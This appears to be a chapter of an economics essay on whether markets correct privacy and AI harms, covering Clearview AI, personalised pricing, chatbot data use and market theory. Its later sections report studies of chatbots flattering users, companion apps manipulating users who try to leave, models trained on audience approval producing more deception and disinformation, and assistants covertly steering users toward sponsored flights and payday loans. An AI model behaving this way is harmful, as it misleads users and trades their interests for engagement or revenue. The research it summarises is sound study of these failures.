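The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview AI under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face scans. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with that law. Its customers had included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage, but since the settlement they have been only government agencies and their contractors. A lawyer quoted in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*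 said Clearview could no longer treat people's faces as "an unrestricted source of profit". Losing every private customer is a substantial cost, although Clearview can still sell to the police, who use the software to identify suspects.

Compensation has been harder to get. People across the United States brought a class action, but the first settlement talks collapsed because Clearview could not afford a large payment. The two sides then agreed that the victims would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or listed on the stock market. Each victim in Illinois would get ten times as much as a victim in most other states, and each victim in California, New York or Virginia would get five times as much.

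Under this deal, the more successful Clearview became, the more money the victims would have received. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal made people endorse the activity they were suing over. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general also opposed it. In July 2026 the appeal court threw out the settlement because nobody had represented the people who were to get only one share. The judges did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company, and they noted a mediator's view that a trial might use up Clearview's assets before it could pay anything.

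The Illinois law has sometimes exposed companies to payments far larger than the harm they did. It allows at least $1,000 for each violation, and courts once counted every scan separately. An employer that scanned a worker's fingerprint 500 times without proper consent could have owed her $500,000. In 2024, Illinois limited damages to one payment per person, so the same worker would now get $1,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the limit also covers cases that were already pending. The old rule could push the returned share well above 100%, at least for companies with enough money to pay.

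European regulators have had less success with Clearview. Italy fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data, but as of 2025 the company had done neither (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*). Britain's privacy regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. One tribunal ruled in 2023 that the company's work fell outside British data protection law, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025 (*UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*). The case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), the Czech journalist Julie Vlačihová treats Clearview as a test of Europe's power to enforce its privacy law and concludes that the test is going badly.

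A fine does nothing to undo the harm if the company never pays it. An order to delete the data could matter much more. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that such an order could end its business.

### Prices set from personal data

Companies can also use personal data to estimate the most each customer would pay. Suppose a product costs $20 to supply and three buyers value it at $100, $70 and $40. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it profits most by charging $70 and selling to two of them. If it knows what each buyer would pay, it can charge each that amount.

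| | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $70 | $100 | $30 | $130 |
| A separate price for each buyer | $150 | $0 | $150 |

The total rises by $20 because the third buyer can now afford the product, but the seller takes that gain and another $30 that used to go to buyers. If the seller judged less precisely what each buyer would pay, buyers would keep some of the benefit, and poorer buyers might pay less than before. Personalised pricing is therefore easier to condemn as unfair than as inefficient.

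Acemoglu points out that data can weaken competition, which should limit what a seller can charge because customers can go elsewhere. If one company knows its regular customers so well that rivals have little hope of winning them, the rivals may stop trying and raise their own prices.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from a study of firms that help retailers set prices. The firms had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. In one hypothetical example from the commission's staff, the software identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. The study is good evidence that companies can use such data to set prices, but it does not show how often they do or how much more people pay.

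Later that year Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, two American advocacy groups, tested prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart. They asked 437 volunteers to look up the same items from the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data. The test could not show why people saw different prices.

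Instacart ended its price tests within weeks of the report. Bad publicity can evidently make a company bear some of the harm from a practice that customers hate. But a single shopper sees only her own price, so customers could not react until hundreds of people had compared theirs.

New York now requires many businesses to label personalized prices with the statement "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A shopper can learn from the label that a company has used her data, but not whether she is paying more or less than other people, so she still has to compare prices to protect herself.

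### What chatbot companies do with conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships in far more detail than they would type into a search engine. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use consumers' conversations to train their models by default, and some kept the conversations indefinitely.

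Anthropic had been an exception until August 2025, when it began asking users whether it could train on their chats. The switch on the consent screen was set to "on" by default. If users left it on, the company could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

In Zuboff's terms, training a better chatbot is partly an improvement to the service, so not all of this data is surplus. Using conversations to target advertisements fits her theory more closely. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its social networks. It did not offer an opt-out, although it left out users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said that it would match them to the conversation, that advertisers would not see people's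 chats, and that users could turn off personalisation. (Whether advertising also changes the answers is a separate question.)

Business customers generally get better privacy terms than consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise not to train their general models on business customers' data by default. A company that buys thousands of subscriptions can read the contract, negotiate and leave, and it may have trade secrets to protect. The difference suggests that privacy is technically feasible and that AI companies provide it when they would otherwise lose valuable customers.

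Even a well-informed user can only make this choice for herself. If she asks a chatbot how to help her depressed sister, she may be happy to share the conversation, but her sister hasn't agreed to that.

### Do people give data away because they value it little?

People may trade their data for a free app even when the trade doesn't leave them better off. This weakens a common reply to complaints about data collection, which is that people say they care about privacy but behave as if they don't. As the story of Ann and Ben illustrates, people ask little for information that others have already revealed, and experiments suggest several other reasons to doubt that such trades benefit them.

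Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza in return. The offer made students much more willing to hand over real addresses, even those who had said they cared about privacy. This is good evidence that survey statements are a poor guide to behaviour. But the students were trading their friends' privacy for pizza, so the experiment may be evidence of data externalities as much as of how little people value privacy.

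In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave each shopper either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Each shopper could then swap cards. About 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

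Both groups had the same choice, so the difference in their behaviour shows that the value people place on privacy depends heavily on their starting point. Most internet services collect data unless users object, which puts users closer to the position of the second group. Low demand for privacy settings is therefore weak evidence that people would have agreed to give up their privacy if they had started with it.

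People may also ignore privacy because it is hard to compare. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011), participants used a search engine to find products and bought them with their own credit cards. When the results showed a simple privacy rating beside each shop, participants tended to choose the more private shops and paid a modest premium, about 60 cents on purchases of around $15. The study suggests that some buyers will pay for privacy once they can see it, though few real shops come with a rating.

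None of these experiments can measure harm that people don't foresee. A shopper who gives up her anonymity for $2 may not be thinking about fraud or a future employer. Her choice shows only what she expected to lose. Any harm could come years later, and she might not be able to trace it to the sale.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple ran a much larger test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Previously, people who objected had to find a setting and change it. Flurry, an analytics firm, estimated that about 4% of American users allowed tracking in the first few weeks. Later estimates were higher, partly because analysts disagreed about whether to count people who had blocked all such requests. In most of those estimates, a majority still refused.

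The result shows that most people were not making an informed choice in favour of tracking when they accepted it earlier. It does not measure how much people would pay for privacy, because refusing was free and took one tap.

The prompt was expensive for advertising companies. Meta estimated in February 2022 that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue that year, compared with total revenue of about $118 billion in 2021. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) finds that online retailers that had relied heavily on Meta's advertisements lost revenue compared with those that had not, and that small retailers were hit hardest. Some of their customers presumably no longer heard about products they would have liked.

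But the change also appears to have reduced financial fraud. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) compared American neighbourhoods with different shares of iPhone users before and after the change. They estimate that a 10% higher share of iPhone users led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud, likely because criminals had less personal data to buy or steal. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else that affects fraud changed in neighbourhoods with many iPhones at the same time. If the estimate is right, fraud victims had been bearing part of the cost of tracking, and they could hardly have traced their losses to an app.

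Apple could afford to protect privacy because it earns most of its money from devices and services, and it had long advertised privacy as a reason to buy an iPhone. Market discipline worked here in the sense that one company profited by limiting another's data collection. Kapczynski criticises Zuboff for preferring a world of companies like Apple to one of companies like Google, and the prompt illustrates Kapczynski's concern. Apple also sells advertisements, and it did not have to show the same prompt for data collected through its own services. Its App Store advertising business grew quickly after the change.

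In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over its app-tracking prompt. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that the way Apple had introduced the prompt was neither necessary nor proportionate, and that it especially hurt smaller app publishers. A company that gains from privacy will protect it where that suits its business, but will have less reason to restrict its own data collection.

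### European privacy law and competition

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to all companies that handle Europeans' data, whatever their business model. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Critics argue that the law protects large companies from smaller rivals, because large companies can afford lawyers and get consent easily.

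Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology firms, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these firms for European visitors. Fewer companies therefore received data about each visitor, as the law intended. But websites mostly dropped small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both effects had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, possibly because websites had come to expect little enforcement.

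The effect on apps seems to have lasted longer. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They find that GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. They estimate that the long-run loss of new apps would reduce users' surplus by about a third. That is a large loss, but they infer the surplus from how much people use apps, so the estimate would not capture the benefit to someone whose data an app no longer collects, or to the friends in her address book.

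A consent law can protect people who refuse tracking while making those who accept easier to track. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a firm that serves online travel sites. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the firm could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers. Many of those who disappeared had probably been deleting their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, and so had looked like a series of new visitors. Once they opted out completely, the firm could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and advertisers valued each of them more, which made up for much of the firm's lost revenue.

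## Flattery, engagement and paid influence in chatbots

Chatbot users can switch to another product when an answer hurts them, whereas loan applicants usually can't punish the maker of the software that rejected them. But some harmful answers are pleasant to read, and if users prefer them, the company can earn more by giving worse advice.

### How revenue reaches a chatbot's answers

Revenue can influence a chatbot at several points. During training, developers adjust the model to produce answers that users or paid reviewers rate highly. Before a release, they may test several versions on small groups of users and choose the one people use most. After the release, the company running the service can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with the user's question but the user normally doesn't see. The company can also place advertisements beside or inside the answers.

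Training a model on user ratings can make it sycophantic, so that it agrees with or flatters users more than the facts support, even if nobody at the company wants this. If users rate agreement slightly higher than honest criticism, the model learns to agree.

This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but people in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. The New York Times later reported that people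 in the trial were also more likely to return each day.

Market discipline worked quickly in this case because the flattery was so obvious that a screenshot was enough to embarrass the company. Milder flattery about a private quarrel is much harder to notice.

### When users prefer the worse advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On some 3,000 general requests for advice, human answers that took a side endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher on average (the wording could mean about 57% or about 86%). They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed every poster, but the models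 cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

Reddit readers may be harsher than a good friend, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. But someone who asks for an outside opinion gains little from a model that often takes her side whether or not she is right.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read an AI answer that either supported them or agreed with the readers who had blamed them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares average ratings from people who received flattering answers and people who received critical ones.

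| Effect of flattering answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

An important weakness of the second experiment is that the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants may have preferred the flattering version because the critical one was unfair to them. The first experiment largely avoids this problem because its critical answers matched the verdict of human readers, and its participants preferred flattery by the same margin. Neither experiment measured whether people actually came back or apologised.

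If the preference carries over to real use, customers are rewarding the harmful version, and a rival that offers franker advice would lose users. Suppose a frank chatbot keeps 60 of every 100 users for another month, a flattering one keeps 66, and each user who stays brings in $10. Flattery earns the company an extra $60. If it also does $200 of damage to those users' relationships, and the company bears none of that harm, the returned share is minus 30% (a $60 gain from $200 of harm).

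Flattery by chatbots involves two of the market failures described earlier. Part of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the friend who never gets an apology. Users also have trouble judging the responses they get. Participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" for the flattering model about as often as other participants did for the critical one.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see that a model is flattering them. Some buyers already have a strong reason to avoid flattery. A software company that pays for an AI model to review its code loses money if the model praises faulty work, so one would expect flattery to be worse in personal advice than in business products.

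### Do newer models flatter less?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, and developers have since reported large reductions in sycophancy. OpenAI released GPT-5, one of the 11, in August 2025 and said it gave sycophantic answers in less than 6% of the company's tests, compared with 14.5% for the previous model. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier Claude model on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions.

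These results suggest that newer models flatter less and that developers can reduce flattery when they try. But the companies' tests differ from Cheng's, so they don't measure how often a 2026 model would still side with someone most people would blame.

Some customers also resist the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, families of some users had sued over harm they attributed to it.

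### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or romantic partner. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so they benefit when users become attached and stay longer.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six popular apps. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a photo that she would miss, and some described the character physically holding her back. The share of replies that used such tactics varied widely:

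| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased their activity in the chat by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people who received an ordinary goodbye did very little afterwards. Curiosity and anger explained the longer conversations better than enjoyment did, so time spent in the app was a poor measure of what users wanted.

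Unlike flattery, these tactics could also hurt the company. In the last experiment, they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the reply was needy or coercive. An app that depends on long-term subscribers may therefore lose money by manipulating them, while one that earns money from each extra minute may gain. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, shows that a companion app can let users leave without using these tactics.

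### Training models to win customers and votes

A developer can also train a model directly on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 fictional customers chose between them. Another language model played the customers, each of whom had a short biography. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou used the same method for voters and social media users, and had a third model check the results for deception and other harmful content.

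The paper's summary gives these results:

- Sales rose by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- Social media engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The harmful content increased even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The "6.3%" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, not that a shop sold 6.3% more goods. The sales and election results combine the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The table instead pairs gains and harms from the same runs, all of which used the customers' comments.

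| Task and model | Contests won against untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is weak because the increase, about three more misleading pitches per thousand, is smaller than the variation between repeated checks. When El and Zou had the untrained model's pitches checked three times, the share counted as misleading ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%. Qwen's increase in disinformation is far too large for such variation to explain, but Llama's disinformation fell in the same task. With a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar traits, populism and misleading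 sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

Human judges partly confirmed the gain in sales, preferring the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as among the simulated customers. But neither the judges nor the simulated customers received the product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product information did not mention the material. A real buyer might have returned the case, left a bad review or complained to a regulator, and a real voter might have heard a rival correct a false claim. The simulation leaves out these reactions, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up information. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what competition for attention can do to a model than of how much deception real buyers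 and voters would tolerate.

Companies can also refuse to help with such training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Steering readers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot is instructed to sell. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading language models. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

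| How the service promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

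A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scores zero.

The instructions to persuade accounted for almost all of the increase from 22.4% to 61.2%. The two groups, which people often compare, also differed in interface, but moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. If a service earned $1 for each sponsored choice, it would earn $268 from 1,000 readers with neutral descriptions and $612 with persuasion.

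Labels did not significantly reduce the effect, which is a problem for laws that rely on disclosure. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The models rarely invented facts. They wrote more about sponsored books, tailored the case for them to the reader, and attached caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. Making the alternatives less appealing predicted success better than praising the sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary these tactics separately.

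The study is strong evidence of influence but weaker evidence of harm. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people the chatbot had persuaded seemed to value their choice about as much as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The software chose sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. A real sponsor, however, may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced, and a loan or a medical product can do much more damage than a disappointing book.

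### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied cases in which the sponsored product was clearly worse for the user. They set up 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site and gave each a system prompt encouraging it to favour certain airlines. A simulated customer then asked the assistant to recommend one of two similar flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

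Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a customer asked to book with a specific, cheaper airline, every model sometimes suggested the sponsored flight. When the models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship an average of 65% of the time, though they did not give false prices or flight times.

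In another test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, while each of the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time. But no model was best at everything. After solving a student's maths problem, Claude 4.5 Opus still promoted a sponsored study service in 25% of its answers, while GPT-5.1 never did.

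All the models received the same commercial instructions, so the differences must come largely from how their developers built them. A developer can evidently train a model that refuses to promote a harmful loan. But the booking site chooses the model, and a site that wants commissions can pick a more compliant one. Its customers are unlikely to know what another model would have told them.

Users can also defend themselves by asking the model, as mentioned earlier, to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one. In *Just Ask for a Table*, this short request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten downloadable models and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, it worked better than changing the system prompt to put the customer first, which only reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

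The method suits flights because the choice depends mostly on price. It may help less with a book or a therapist, where the descriptions in the table could be slanted. It is also unlikely to protect someone who urgently needs cash, since they may not stop to ask for a comparison. In the payday loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000.

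### How ads in ChatGPT work

Salvi's and Wu's experiments put the advertising inside the answer. OpenAI promises to keep the two apart. In OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would label them and separate them visually. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, describes the current arrangement:

- Adults may see ads on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive plans have none.
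- Ads normally appear below the answer. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.
- A separate system chooses the ads by their relevance and by how much advertisers bid. ChatGPT itself can't see an ad unless the user shares it.
- Ads do not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics.
- People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation.

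The system that selects ads also uses a language model. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the system interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the winning ad.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT resembles Salvi's neutral chatbot more than the persuasive one, so the experiments aren't evidence that ChatGPT steers its users today. They do indicate how much a company could gain by abandoning such a promise, and how few users might notice.

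That gain could become tempting as the business grows. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the company offered ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the company's finance chief said in early December that the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. The pre-holiday rate is only about $1.70 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so OpenAI has a strong incentive to earn more from each of them.

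OpenAI says that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for time spent. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from ads. That is good evidence that clearly labelled ads had not driven people away, but much weaker evidence that answers were free of commercial influence, because users who couldn't detect the influence would have little reason to lose trust. Outsiders would need access to the model's instructions, training goals and records to check for such influence. The company has also changed its mind about advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort.

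### Who gains when ads pay for the service

The best argument for advertising is that it pays for access for people who would otherwise get little or none. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a company with no competitors that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. Without ads, the company may not offer a useful cheap plan, even if some people would pay more for the plan than it costs to run, because customers on expensive plans would switch to it. Advertising revenue can make the cheap plan worth offering.

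In the same model, ads can also hurt users who never see them. Suppose a subscriber values an ad-free plan at $30 a month, and the middle plan would leave her $12 better off than having no plan. The company can charge her at most $18 for the ad-free plan, since she would switch if it cost more. If ads make the middle plan less useful and cut that benefit to $8, the company can charge her $22 for the same ad-free service.

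In the model, a moderate limit on ads therefore sometimes gives consumers a larger total benefit than either a complete ban or unlimited advertising, because it protects the quality of the service while leaving some revenue to pay for it. Competition would weaken the effect on prices, since subscribers could move to another company, and most people who use AI tools already use more than one. The argument also supports only the advertising needed to fund the service. Ads below an answer can fund free access without the chatbot arguing for the sponsor's product.

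Some AI companies have rejected advertising to protect users' trust. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads and that sponsors would not influence its answers. It left open the possibility of changing this policy, but said it would explain its reasons if it did. The Financial Times reported the same month that Perplexity, an AI search company that was among the first to try ads, was abandoning them because it feared that users would start to doubt its answers.

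These decisions fit the market reply, since each company expects to gain customers by avoiding a conflict of interest. They are also easier for companies with other income, such as Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses. But a company without ads can still profit from flattery, because subscribers who like being told they are right may be more likely to renew.

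## The case that markets correct the harms

Defenders of markets argue that a company usually loses more than it gains by harming people, because customers leave, rivals sell something safer, and courts and insurers make it pay for any remaining harm. An AI company that turns down advertising to keep its users' trust is behaving as they expect. They also warn that early rules for a new technology tend to lock in bad solutions.

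### Why a harmful product might not pay

Milton and Rose Friedman's *Free to Choose* (1980) is the best-known popular statement of this view. A shopper who gets poor goods from one store can go to another, so storekeepers look for goods that suit her whether or not they care about her. She doesn't have to be an expert, because department stores check quality on her behalf, manufacturers such as General Electric have a valuable name to protect, and private laboratories test products. A company that makes a serious mistake may go out of business, while a government agency that makes one is likely to get a bigger budget.

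Much of this also applies to AI. A small business that wants an AI bookkeeping tool can buy it through a cloud company with its own reputation to protect, read reviews, and cancel after a month if the totals are wrong.

Reputation keeps a company honest only under certain conditions, which Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out. They assume that no court enforces promises, that customers cannot judge quality before they buy, and that all of them hear about it when a company cheats. The company then chooses between a steady profit every year and a larger profit once. It stays honest as long as

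profit from cheating once ÷ yearly profit from honesty < (1 + r) / r

where r is the interest rate and "profit" means earnings beyond a normal return. At an interest rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 11. A company that earns $10 million a year by selling carefully tested models will keep testing them unless skipping the tests would bring in more than $110 million in one year.

If competition has pushed prices down to cost, a company makes no yearly profit from honesty and gains from any cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay more than the fully competitive price to get quality they can't check in advance. This complicates the usual advice to add more competitors. Unhappy customers need somewhere else to go, but companies also need profits they are afraid to lose. A brand that was expensive to build also reassures customers, because the company can't resell it after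 ruining its reputation.

The theory depends on customers knowing which company made a product and finding out when it is bad. If only one customer in five learns that a model was untested, the company in the example risks $20 million of future profit instead of $100 million. In a survey of research on enforcing contracts, MacLeod finds that the usefulness of repeat purchases depends heavily on the type of good. Repeat purchases do little for a jobseeker whom screening software rejects, since she bought nothing and may not know who made the software.

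### Bargaining with the people outside the sale

Defenders of markets often cite Ronald Coase on harms that fall on outsiders. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) points out that such harm is reciprocal, because protecting the victim imposes a loss on whoever was causing the harm. Its main example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy crops worth $3. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and the rancher gives up that payment by keeping it. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law affects who pays but not the number of cattle.

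The person harmed may also be able to prevent the harm more easily than anyone else. In Coase's example, a fence costs $9 a year and would stop four steers from destroying crops worth $10. A chatbot user can similarly protect themselves with little effort by adding a short request for a neutral comparison table.

This result requires bargaining to cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". Medema (2020) describes the costless bargains as a convenient fiction that Coase used to expose flaws in the standard case for taxing harm. Coase never meant to offer a theorem. People who cite the "Coase theorem" as proof that markets correct externalities therefore miss his conclusion that "all solutions have costs" and that economists should compare how markets, firms and governments handle each problem in practice.

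Coase suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he thought it could well be the better choice when a harm affects many people, as smoke does. *Free to Choose* makes a similar concession, recommending that the government charge companies for each unit of pollution they release. Clearview AI's business resembles smoke more than Coase's example of straying cattle, because the company could hardly negotiate with everyone who appears in its billions of photographs.

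### The case for waiting

Even where markets work badly, regulators may do worse. The Friedmans ask readers to imagine an official deciding whether to approve a new drug. If she approves one that kills people, her name will be on every front page. If she rejects one that would have saved thousands, hardly anyone will know, because the people who die never learn what could have helped them. She will therefore tend to be too cautious. According to *Free to Choose*, the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The cost of developing one rose from about $500,000 to $54 million by 1978, far faster than inflation.

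The book's best example of a rule that spread a bad solution is a flame-resistance standard for children's pyjamas, which an American safety agency tightened in 1973. The cheapest way to meet it was to treat the cloth with a chemical called Tris, which was soon in about 99% of children's sleepwear. Tris turned out to be a potent carcinogen, and the agency banned it from children's clothing in 1977. The Friedmans argue that without the standard only some manufacturers would have used Tris, so people would have discovered the danger before millions of children were wearing it.

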